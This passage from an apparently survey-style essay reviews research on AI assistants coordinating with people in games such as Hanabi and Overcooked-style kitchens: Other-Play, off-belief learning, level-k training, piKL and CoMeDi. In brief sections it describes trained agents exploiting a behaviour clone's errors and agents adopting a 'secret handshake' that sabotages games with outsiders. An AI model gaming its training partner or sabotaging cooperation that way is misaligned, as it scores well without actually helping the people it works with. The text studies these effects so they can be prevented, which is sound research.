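The human study included only the simplest role-play simulator, so it may overstate the advantage of human data. On a benchmark built from real conversations, assistants trained with that simulator met 53.6% of the requirements, those trained with better role-play simulators met up to 57.7%, and the one trained with the human-data simulator met 61.5%. Using a larger model for role-play brought no clear gain, but a larger human-data simulator raised the result to 64.8%.

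*MIMESIS* (2026) also argues for simulators that learn from people. Across eight environments, agents trained with such a simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and the advantage held with nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. This is encouraging, although all nine were still simulated.

A role-play simulator can also be good enough to produce an assistant that people prefer. In Wu and colleagues' study, 201 people wrote documents with their assistant, the original model or a version prompted to ask questions. People who used Wu and colleagues' assistant reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. The prompted version took the longest, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

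It isn't clear why this training helped when the role-play training in the later study didn't. The two studies used different assistants and different rewards. Wu and colleagues' reward compared the result with a known goal and penalised length, while Suh and colleagues had language models judge the conversation. A useful reward may make up for some of the simulator's faults, but neither study tested this.

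Wu and colleagues' participants were also unusually well prepared to answer questions. They had already answered some about their topic before the chat began, and the study required at least eight turns. They were therefore quite similar to the patient user in the simulator's prompt. The study shows that the assistant can help people willing to work with it, but it can't show how many would have quit after the second question.

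## Is it safer to assume that the human follows no convention?

An assistant that assumes the human follows no convention avoids reading too much into what people do, but it can miss what they mean. If it takes a hint of "red" to mean only that a card is red, it can't mistake a random hint for an instruction, but it also misses real instructions.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved a theorem about a similar choice, for robots that learn what a person wants by watching them. In one of their examples, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to a place that they can reach equally well by either route. The theorem concerns two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

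- The literal human simply pursues the goal. If grass is allowed, they are equally likely to take either route.
- The literal robot assumes that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human acts so as to teach the literal robot. If grass is allowed, they always walk on it, to show that it is.
- The pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic.

Even the literal robot infers something about the person's reasons, because it assumes that they are trying to reach the goal. It only leaves out the possibility that they are also trying to tell it something.

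Suppose that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot concludes that grass is allowed with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The pedagogic robot concludes that grass is certainly forbidden, since a teacher would otherwise have walked on it.

To see what these conclusions are worth, suppose the robot can then cross the grass, which gains 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't, or go round for nothing. At a probability of 1/3, crossing is still worthwhile, so the literal robot always crosses. The pedagogic robot crosses only if it saw the person do so. Their average scores are:

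| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

### The theorem and its proof

Milli and Dragan proved that the same order holds in every game in which the human and the robot share one payoff. Write $U(H, R)$ for that payoff, with $L$ for literal and $P$ for pedagogic. Then

$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P).$$

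The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_P$ is the best response to $H_P$, so $R_L$ can't do better with that human.
2. $H_P$ does at least as well as $H_L$ when the partner is $R_L$.
3. $R_L$ is the best response to $H_L$, so $R_P$ can't do better with that human.

The theorem requires the robot to compute an exact best response to the human it assumes. The requirement on the human is much weaker. They can teach badly, as long as their teaching leaves the literal robot no worse off than no teaching would. Milli and Dragan call such teaching an improving response.

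By the theorem, a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human, who isn't teaching. But a designer usually has to choose one robot without knowing which human it will meet. Both robots do worst with the literal human, and in that worst case the theorem guarantees that the literal robot scores at least as high as the pedagogic one.

The pedagogic robot can still be better on average. In the grass example, if a fraction $q$ of people are teachers, it averages $0.75 + 0.75q$, which is more than the literal robot's 1 when $q$ is above a third. The ranking also covers only these two kinds of human, and someone who behaves in a third way could change it.

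### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on routes from 60 people, which other researchers had collected for a 2016 experiment. Each person crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The robot had to work out from the route which one applied.

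One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group also earned one for the points a learner scored in a different grid after seeing their route. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours, and some walked in loops over safe tiles.

As the theorem predicts, the literal robot was significantly more accurate with the teaching group than the pedagogic robot was with the other group. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both worked with the teaching group. That difference wasn't significant, so the safest reading is that the pedagogic robot gained nothing from its assumption, even with the group for which the assumption should have been right.

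In simulations where teachers behaved exactly as the model expected, the pedagogic robot did outperform the literal one. So the problem was the model of teachers, even though it was a leading model from cognitive science with settings chosen to match this kind of data. Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching much, since the pedagogic model described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest didn't, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

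That would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify, and those departures hurt the pedagogic robot's performance more.

### Better predictions, worse conclusions

In Milli and Dragan's study, the pedagogic robot did no better when it used a more accurate model of people. That model mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour, and it predicted the teaching group's moves far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model did.

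They explain how this can happen with a small numerical example, which is easier to follow with drinks. Of nine people, three want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers reach for the teapot and one fills the kettle. Two of the coffee drinkers fill the kettle and four reach for the grinder. Two models both describe the tea drinkers correctly but differ about the coffee drinkers:

| Model | Chance that a coffee drinker fills the kettle | Chance that they reach for the grinder |
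|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the coffee drinkers exactly, and it gives the nine observed actions four times the probability that model B does. Now a robot uses each model to guess the drink, starting from even odds. The teapot and the grinder leave no doubt, so only the kettle matters. With model A, the robot stays at even odds when someone fills the kettle. With model B, it gives coffee a probability of 2/3, and two of the three people who filled the kettle did want coffee. The probability of all nine correct drinks is $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$ under model A and $(1/3)(2/3)^2 = 4/27$ under model B, which is higher. (The paper prints 8/81 for model B, apparently a slip, since that would reverse the result.)

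The example is slightly biased against model A, because coffee is twice as common as tea here and model B's mistake happens to make up for the robot's wrong starting odds. With the right odds, model A would do as well as model B on the kettle. But the general point still holds, because a model can also predict people well by capturing things unrelated to what they want, such as how fast they walk.

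### The odd lever

An assistant may not be able to tell whether a person is teaching, but it can avoid relying on choices that a stranger could not guess. Other-Play, a training method from Hu and colleagues, does this for one kind of choice.

In a variation on the lever game, nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9, and two strangers score only if they pull the same lever. The nine better levers are indistinguishable, so strangers who each pick one of them at random match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If they both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 points. An agent trained in self-play never learns to do this, because it can settle on one of the 1-point levers with its own copy.

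The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of swapping labels that leave the game unchanged. During training, the agent then plays with a copy of itself whose labels have been through a random swap. If $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' halves of a joint policy and $\phi$ is the swap, Other-Play looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

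In Hanabi, the swaps exchange the colours. "Red means discard your first card" is useless to a partner for whom red may be blue, so the agent doesn't learn it. Ranks keep their labels because players must build the stacks in order. Adding Other-Play to the agent that had averaged 2.52 points in cross-play raised its average to 15.32.

Swapping the colours does not remove a convention that treats them all alike, so some Other-Play agents still use colour hints to send a message about the fifth card.

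Hu and colleagues also ran the small human test in which Other-Play averaged 15.8 points and self-play 9.2. They recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, and each played one game with each agent. Each deck was used twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time. The Other-Play teams lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% for the self-play teams. Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two ($p = 0.004$).

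*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that Other-Play can still leave several equally good but incompatible solutions, so two separate runs may end with different ones. The paper proves that adding a tie-breaking rule fixes this. But an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is itself a convention, and Other-Play was supposed to work without one.

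### Interpreting the past one way and predicting the future another

Other-Play limits which conventions an agent can learn, but the agent still infers meaning from its partner's moves. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls how much meaning the agent infers.

SPARTA used one blueprint both to interpret the partner's past moves and to predict their future ones. Off-belief learning separates the two. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy, $\pi_0$, had produced them, and it expects everyone to follow $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning, from then on. In Hanabi, it values an action $a$ at

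$$Q(a) = \sum_h b_0(h)\,V_1(h, a).$$

Here $b_0(h)$ is the probability of hand $h$ if all past moves came from $\pi_0$, and $V_1(h, a)$ is the expected final score if the hand is $h$, the agent takes action $a$, and everyone follows $\pi_1$ afterwards.

At the first level, the base policy chooses its moves at random. A random partner is as likely to point out a useless card as a playable one, so a hint of "green" shows the agent only which of its cards are green and which are not. The agent can also count the cards in view, but it can't infer that a green card is ready to play, or that a partner who left a card unplayed had a reason.

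The assistant can still give useful hints. It expects its partner to act sensibly on facts from now on, so it will use a hint token to show them that a card is the red 1 they need. But it won't expect them to guess anything it hasn't shown them.

This also prevents arbitrary conventions from developing. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the rules and on $b_0$, which the base policy fixes in advance. Those values determine what the agent will do on the last turn, which determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues proved that the result is a single policy, so separate training runs should all reach it, though the agent needs a little randomness in its choices to deal with ties. The proof works only if players take turns. In the lever game, where both players pull at once, off-belief learning is the same as self-play.

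The agent can then learn a second level, with the first-level policy as the base. At this level, it assumes that its partner's past hints gave useful facts and that their moves had sensible reasons. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that they can see something wrong with it. The third level builds on the second in the same way.

Hu and colleagues trained four levels and paired them with other agents. Rank Bot and Colour Bot hint mostly at ranks and at colours, and Clone Bot is a behaviour clone of people on a board-game website:

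| Agent | Own copy | Separate runs | Rank Bot | Colour Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

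Level 1 averages nearly 21 points without any conventions, and both the colour and the rank are known for more than 60% of the cards it plays. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot means little, because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent.

Between levels 2 and 4, scores rise with Colour Bot but fall with Rank Bot. The higher levels seem to develop their own convention, which suits partners who hint at colours. It developed more predictably than a self-play convention would, but a partner may still not share it.

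### Level-k reasoning

The levels resemble those in level-k reasoning, an older idea from economics. There, a level-0 player acts at random, and a player at each higher level makes the best response to the level below. A level-1 player therefore expects its partner to *keep* acting at random, which off-belief learning doesn't assume.

Hu and colleagues show what this costs in the light-switch game, where Alice can pay 5 points to let Bob see the animal before he guesses. If Bob chooses at random between a right answer (10 points), a wrong one (−10) and backing out (half a point), removing the wall earns

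$$-5 + \frac{10 - 10 + 0.5}{3} \approx -4.8$$

on average. Alice can get 1 point by backing out immediately, so a player who expects a random Bob does that. Hu and colleagues tested a related method, in which each player expects a mixture of all the levels below. Its first level backed out, and its higher levels went straight to arbitrary meanings for the light. The first level of off-belief learning removed the wall and earned 5 points with every partner. At higher levels, though, the off-belief agents also began to differ between runs, which Hu and colleagues put down to noise in situations that rarely came up in training.

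Level-k agents had also done poorly in Hanabi, but mainly because of how researchers trained them. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained five levels at the same time instead of finishing each before starting the next. The top level's cross-play score rose from 17.17 to 22.14.

If an agent trains with a partner from the level below that has already finished training, it can learn that partner's quirks. Level-5 agents trained this way lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with their own level-4 partner, but in 19.8% of games with level-4 agents from other runs. When the levels trained simultaneously, the partner kept changing, and the rate with level-4 agents from other runs fell to 0.6%.

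Cui and colleagues also trained an agent as a best response to all the levels together, and it averaged 16.59 with Clone Bot. They report this as a new record, above the 16.00 they list for off-belief learning. The off-belief paper gives 16.76 for the same level, so the two methods look about equal. The level-k method is easier to apply, because off-belief training needs a simulator that can restart the game from imagined hands.

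### What a literal partner misses

People usually have a reason for the hints they give, and an agent that ignores the reason loses information. In the table of off-belief scores, an agent scores about 2.5 points more with Clone Bot at level 2 than at level 1, and more than 3 points more with a copy of itself at level 4 than at level 1.

The higher levels gain these points by making plays that look riskier. Fukushima and colleagues calculated that if the player knew only the literal facts, 7.8% of level 1's plays and 24.1% of level 5's would fail. The actual failure rates were about 6% and 2%, so level 5's plays were much safer than they looked. Human pairs beat the literal prediction by even more, partly through hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Fukushima and Puphal found that no off-belief level learns to use such hints.

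A literal assumption stops the assistant from misreading the person, but the person still reads meaning into what the assistant does. A level-1 agent might point out a red card because the fact could be useful later, but a person who expects hints to mean "play this" will play the card and lose a life. That would fit the earlier finding that people's plays failed more than twice as often with an agent that ignored intent when choosing hints as with the best agent that considered it.

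### How the methods compare now

Other-Play has held up well when tested with agents from different versions of the program. The original idea was that separate engineers could each build an agent from the same description, but researchers had nearly always tested it by running one program several times. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 versions of the program for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Nobody appears to have run the same check on off-belief learning.

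The designer may not even need to list the symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that ordinary self-play often produces compatible agents if the designer rewards them for acting unpredictably during training and has them take their most likely action after training.

Being compatible with one another doesn't make these agents compatible with people. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* compares several methods in two-player Hanabi. One set of test partners consists of human proxies from a public benchmark. Another is the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows the beginners' rules of a convention system that many online players learn. The average scores were:

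| Agent | Others of its kind | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Unpredictable self-play | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, without the written rules | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the written rules | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by Claude's program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

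Unpredictable self-play produced agents that cooperated almost perfectly with one another and did no better than ordinary self-play with the human proxies.

Off-belief learning did much better with the proxies. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, who built the proxies, had found the same in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). In their tests, a level-4 off-belief agent averaged 21.04 with the proxies, compared with 13.91 for Other-Play. The proxies averaged 22.76 with each other. That is a strong result for an agent that had never seen a human game, and real people have also rated off-belief agents highly.

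The same kind of agent scored only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot. This result doesn't isolate the effect of assuming no convention, because a level-4 agent draws many inferences, and many were probably wrong for this partner. A level-1 agent might have done better by inferring less, but the comparison doesn't include one. The scoring is also harsh, since a team that loses all its lives gets zero.

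Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to play the games, and in one condition it was given the beginners' rules. Having the rules raised the program's score with the bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot averages with a copy of itself. Claude probably knew something about the rules even when it wasn't given them. In a quiz on the same rules, the four models tested earned between 83% and 89% of the available points for recall.

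The last row of the table shows a neural network that learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from Claude's program. It kept the program's conventions and played better, and it scored slightly higher with the bot than the bot did with itself.

The written rules didn't help Claude's own program when it played with the human proxies. It scored 19.34 without the rules and 18.17 with them. The proxies learned from people who, according to Dizdarević and colleagues, often mix and adapt the conventions within a single game.

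## Does learning from human data or from many partners solve the problem?

A designer can train an assistant on records of what people did instead of guessing how they play. The usual method, which Carroll and colleagues used for their kitchen agents, is to build a behaviour clone from the records and then train the assistant as a best response to it. If the clone were perfect, the assistant would be the ideal partner for the people in the records. Real clones have errors, and the assistant tends to learn to exploit them.

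### How an assistant exploits a clone

Write $\hat{\pi}_H$ for the clone, $\pi_H$ for the person it imitates, and $e(\pi)$ for the amount by which the clone overstates the score of an assistant with policy $\pi$. Then

$$J(\pi, \hat{\pi}_H) = J(\pi, \pi_H) + e(\pi).$$

Training maximises the left-hand side, so it can prefer a policy with a large error to one that is better with people.

Suppose nobody in the records ever hints at the same card twice in a row. The clone will still respond to a repeated hint, but its response will be arbitrary. If it happens to play its newest card, the assistant can learn to repeat a hint whenever that card is ready to play. The two will score well together, but a person would just wonder why the hint was repeated.

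Hu and colleagues suspected something like this in their 2022 work on playing Hanabi with people. They trained a clone on about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, where teams averaged 15.88 points. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.72, partly because the clone always takes its most likely move. An ordinary best response to the clone averaged 23.19 with it, which the researchers considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner. The score alone doesn't confirm their suspicion, since a strong player also raises a weak partner's score legitimately.

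Clones also often play worse than the strong players they imitate. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses chess clones that learned from players at different levels. The clones of stronger players played better than the clones of weaker ones, but the gap was much smaller than the gap between the players themselves. Copying moves apparently doesn't capture much of the planning behind them. An assistant that practises only with such a clone gets little experience of a partner who plans ahead.

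### Searching without leaving human play behind

Jacob and colleagues' answer was piKL, a method that searches for better moves but penalises moves that people rarely make. It chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) \propto \text{anchor}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $\text{anchor}(a)$ is the probability the clone gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the score search predicts for it. This policy maximises average $Q$ minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from the clone, where divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

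When $\lambda$ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every action and piKL copies the clone. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, piKL takes the action with the highest predicted score, much as SPARTA does. In between, $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate between points and human habit. An unusual action $b$ becomes more likely than the usual action $a$ only if

$$Q(b) - Q(a) > \lambda \ln\frac{\text{anchor}(a)}{\text{anchor}(b)}.$$

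If people choose $a$ ten times as often as $b$, the logarithm is about 2.3. The unusual action then has to gain more than 4.6 points when $\lambda = 2$, but only 0.23 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

A moderate amount of search can make a clone more human-like as well as stronger. Jacob and colleagues used a closely related kind of search in chess and Go, and it raised the clone's accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900 to 1999 and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. With some of the settings that improved accuracy, the clone with search also beat the plain clone in more than 90% of games. When the search gave too little weight to human habit, it predicted human moves less accurately than the plain clone did.

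The 2022 Hanabi agent, piKL3, uses this idea in three steps:

1. The researchers generated 250,000 games with piKL, giving each player a $\lambda$ of around 1, 2, 5 or 10, and trained a new human model on them. The model takes the level of $\lambda$ as an input, so it can imitate players of different strengths. With a copy of itself, it averages from 21.81 points at the most clone-like level to 22.66 at the strongest.
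2. They trained the assistant as a best response to this model, but with a bonus for actions that the original clone considers likely ($\lambda = 0.1$). A trick like the repeated hint now has to earn enough to make up for its rarity.
3. During play, the assistant also searches, with its own trained policy as the anchor. A high $\lambda$ of 2 keeps it close to that policy unless it is about to make a serious mistake.

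The last step still assumes a partner policy, because its rollouts use the human model to simulate the person. That model has a much better basis than a blueprint from self-play, but it describes the players of one website.

### What happened with people

In the first of two experiments, 56 people each played one game with a human expert, one with the plain best response to the clone and one with piKL3. The order was random, usernames hid who was who, and nobody could chat. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero, and these were the average scores:

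| People tested | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The other two participants had only just learned the rules.

The difference between the two AI agents was not significant. Their lead over the human experts is also uncertain. piKL3 was 2.64 points ahead on average, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 if the two sets of games are treated as independent. A paired comparison could be more precise, since the same people played with every partner.

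The table's bottom row shows that experts averaged 23.14 with other experts, well above their scores with either AI agent, even though they could not agree on anything beforehand. Hu and colleagues think this is because the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which its members recognise easily. The recruited experts averaged only 9.12 with beginners. Five hundred hours of practice evidently doesn't help much with a partner who reads hints differently, so humans have this problem too.

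In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two AI agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 21.21 points with the plain best response and 22.23 with piKL3 ($p = 0.097$). They achieved perfect scores in 22.5% of games with the plain best response and 31.9% with piKL3 ($p = 0.058$). Both results favour piKL3, but neither is strong evidence.

Even if the improvement is real, its cause is unclear. piKL3 differs from the plain best response in its human model, its training and its use of search, and the researchers couldn't run enough games to test these changes separately. The experts also had up to ten games to learn how each agent played, so some of the high scores may come from people adapting to the AI.

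A study of a different task gives some support to the first step, the better human model. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds. To model the builder, the researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people.

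After 10 minutes, people building alone had completed 80% of a house on average. A clone had completed only 41%, while a piKL model based on the same clone had completed 75% and predicted people's actions almost as well as the clone did. Models that had only learned to build efficiently were much faster than people and predicted their actions very badly. In simulations, the piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, including when those assistants worked with other human models.

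Participants rated an assistant trained with a piKL human model 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The participants didn't try an assistant trained the same way with a plain clone as its human model, so only the simulations show what the better human model contributed.

### Training with many partners

A designer without human records can create varied artificial partners instead. In fictitious co-play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, the designer trains several self-play agents and keeps partly trained versions of each as less skilled partners. The assistant then trains with all of them. However, the separately trained agents may differ only in trivial ways, such as the route they walk to the same pot.

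CoMeDi, the method in Sarkar and colleagues' 2023 paper, searches for conventions that don't work together, adding one at a time. Each new pair of agents earns a reward for scoring well together and a penalty for scoring well with the earlier convention it is most compatible with. A difference in walking routes doesn't reduce the penalty, because agents who take different routes can still serve the soup together.

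Agents can cheat by keeping an old convention and adding a secret handshake. For example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start and sabotages the game if the other doesn't pick it up. The pair then scores badly with outsiders, so its old convention looks new.

To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some practice games with a random mix of moves made with the usual partner and moves made with an outsider. The usual partners then finish the game together and earn the normal reward, so an agent that begins sabotaging after a missed handshake will lose points in some of these games. In a small test game about walking along a beam, agents trained without this safeguard stepped off the beam in 16% of their games with outsiders, which ended the game with a large penalty, while agents trained with it never stepped off.

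The researchers then trained one assistant on eight conventions and had 25 people play with it in Coordination Ring, the kitchen where cooks tend to collide. Its average score was 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without the safeguard, 2.24 for an agent whose practice partners differed only in the actions they chose, and 2.08 for a self-play agent. People playing with an expert human partner averaged 3.25 ($p = 0.045$ versus CoMeDi).

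When the researchers classified what the participants did, 20 of the 25 most often followed the first convention, the ordinary self-play one, yet the self-play agent still came last. Differences in people's preferred conventions therefore may not fully explain why CoMeDi did well. Nobody followed a single convention throughout, and a large part of its advantage may come from responding well when a person departs from their usual convention. That would fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that many failures in these kitchens come from unfamiliar situations.

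CoMeDi's practice partners all try to earn the game's official reward. The person who dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup is not trying to earn that reward, so Yu and colleagues gave some practice partners different preferences. They assigned random values to events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and trained each of these partners to maximise the total value of the events while its teammate pursued the official score. After removing near-duplicates, they trained the assistant with 36 partners, half of which had these hidden preferences.

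When the other cook was a simple program that only put tomatoes in pots, this assistant averaged 277.9 points. Three assistants trained without biased partners averaged between 15.6 and 23.3.

The researchers also divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. In the kitchen from the tomato-soup example, the new assistant spoiled a partly filled tomato pot 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other assistants. It correctly added a tomato 1.41 times on average, which the others never did. With people who preferred onions, it scored about the same as the others, so the extra flexibility did little harm. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, teams with the new assistant averaged 382.5 points, compared with 316.8 to 323.5 for the other teams.

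The main limitation is that the designer has to list the events people might care about. A list that covers only ingredients and deliveries would not represent a cook who wants the left side of the kitchen to themselves.

Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Six partners first learned by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, and the assistant then trained with early, middle and late versions of each. The assistant also learned to predict the kitchen's state one step ahead, which requires some prediction of the partner's next action.

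In the test with 73 people, the new assistant significantly outscored the agent trained in many kitchens alone and four agents that had practised in the test kitchens, including one trained with CoMeDi. The new assistant had never seen those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Its practice partners were less varied than CoMeDi's by one measure of how differently partners act in the same situation (0.30 versus 0.43). Training in many kitchens and learning to predict the next step probably both helped, but the study didn't separate their effects in a test with people.

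Artificial variety has worked less well in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an assistant with 144 partners, made by saving 36 self-play agents at four stages of training. It averaged 14.01 points with their human proxies. A best response to a clone averaged 19.41, even though the clone learned from a small set of games and averaged only 2.12 with the same proxies. A reasonable explanation is that a kitchen allows only a few sensible ways to share the work, so random training runs will find many of them, but they are much less likely to invent the meanings that a community of Hanabi players gives to its hints.

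### Do human proxies keep human conventions?

The comparison between those two assistants is only as reliable as the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues built the two-player proxies for their benchmark, AH2AC2, from 101,096 games on hanab.live. They first trained two clones, which were brittle. Two copies of one clone lost all their lives in 11% of games, and two copies of the other did so in 18%. They then improved the clones by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices, and the failures fell to 0.1% or less.

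Self-play is the kind of training that produces private conventions, so the researchers checked whether the proxies still played like people. The proxies correctly predicted 63% of human moves in games they hadn't seen, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they came from. The human move was among a proxy's two most likely choices 82% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information from direct hints about the cards they played.

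The last two checks are weak tests of conventions. Two groups of players could hint equally often and know the same facts about their cards, yet use the same hint to mean opposite things. Predicting moves is a better test, but the average includes many moves any sensible player would make.

Removing the penalty was a more convincing test. Without it, the further training produced agents that did badly with both the proxies and the clones, so the penalty had preserved something that matters for cooperation.

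However, a partner doesn't seem to need the community's rules to do well with the proxies. The off-belief agent did well with them despite failing with the bot that follows the beginners' rules. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, another agent, guided by a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from those rules, scored nearly 22 with both the proxies and the bot. The proxies can therefore cooperate with a partner that follows the rules and with one that mostly doesn't. Their scores don't show whether experienced people are equally flexible or less so.

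The benchmark can also overstate the performance of assistants that learned from the same records. A best response to a clone of the full dataset averaged 22.59 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies average with one another. But the proxies also began as clones of that dataset, so they probably share some of the first clone's mistakes. In the 2022 study, the plain best response averaged 23.19 with its own clone, 21.21 with experts over repeated games and 16.73 with the mixed group of 56. Differences in skill explain some of that drop, though nobody knows how much.

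Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test of their proxies is to have people play with them, which they left to future work.

### Covering a convention is different from recognising it

An assistant that has practised with a person's convention may still not know that this person is using it. Suppose two players each pull a left or right lever at the same moment in each of ten rounds, and earn a point whenever their choices match. In training, 70% of partners always pull the left lever and 30% always pull the right.

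An assistant with no memory does best by always pulling left, which earns 7 points on average. If an assistant trained with the same partners can remember the first round, it can pull left once and then match its partner for the other nine, which earns an average of $0.7 + 9 = 9.7$.

This difference is easy to miss when researchers measure how well a set of conventions covers the people an assistant might meet. Sarkar and colleagues define the coverage of a set $D$ as

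$$S(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\Big[\max_{\pi \in D} J(\pi, \pi_H)\Big].$$

The formula takes the maximum inside the average, so it picks the best convention separately for each person. In the lever example, a set containing "always left" and "always right" has a perfect coverage of 10. The assistant without memory still earns only 7, because nobody tells it which convention to use.

Sarkar and colleagues' assistant chooses its actions from what it can currently see, and they suggest using the history of play as a next step. In a kitchen, the current view is often enough, because an assistant that sees a half-filled tomato pot can add a tomato without working out what its partner likes. In Hanabi, two partners can give the same hint in the same position and mean different things, and only their earlier moves might show which meaning applies.

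Zhang and colleagues' assistant does use the history of play, but the researchers found that its internal state reflects broad skill more than any particular partner's intentions. The assistant acts on roughly how skilled the partner is. In one position in Coordination Ring, it drops its onion in the nearest pot if the partner is skilled, expecting them to add another. With a less skilled partner, it tends to go to a pot that needs only one more onion.

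There is some direct evidence that inferring a partner's strategy helps beyond training with many partners. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a study with 119 participants, an agent designed to infer its partner's strategy scored significantly higher with people than an agent that played a best response to a population of partners.

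## How can an assistant work out which convention the human is using?

If every partner in the lever game either always pulls left or always pulls right, the assistant can tell which kind it has after one round. People are harder to read. A cook who steps towards the plates probably means to serve, but a cook going to get the onions might take the same step. The assistant has to decide how much that step should change its expectations, and whether it is then confident enough to act on them.

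The usual method keeps a belief over partner policies, much as SPARTA keeps one over hidden cards. The designer lists some policies that the person might follow and gives each one a prior, its probability before the person has done anything. After every action by the person, the assistant updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action that earns the most on average over the whole list. Write $b(k)$ for the probability of policy $k$, $x$ for the person's action, and $Q_k(a)$ for the reward the assistant expects from its own action $a$ if the person follows policy $k$. Then

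$$b'(k) = \frac{b(k)\,\pi_k(x)}{\sum_j b(j)\,\pi_j(x)}, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_k b'(k)\,Q_k(a).$$

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) sets out a general version of this approach. It calls the listed policies "types", Harsanyi's term for a player's private information. A type can be any program, including one that learns during the game or reacts to the assistant's actions.

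### From even odds to nine in ten

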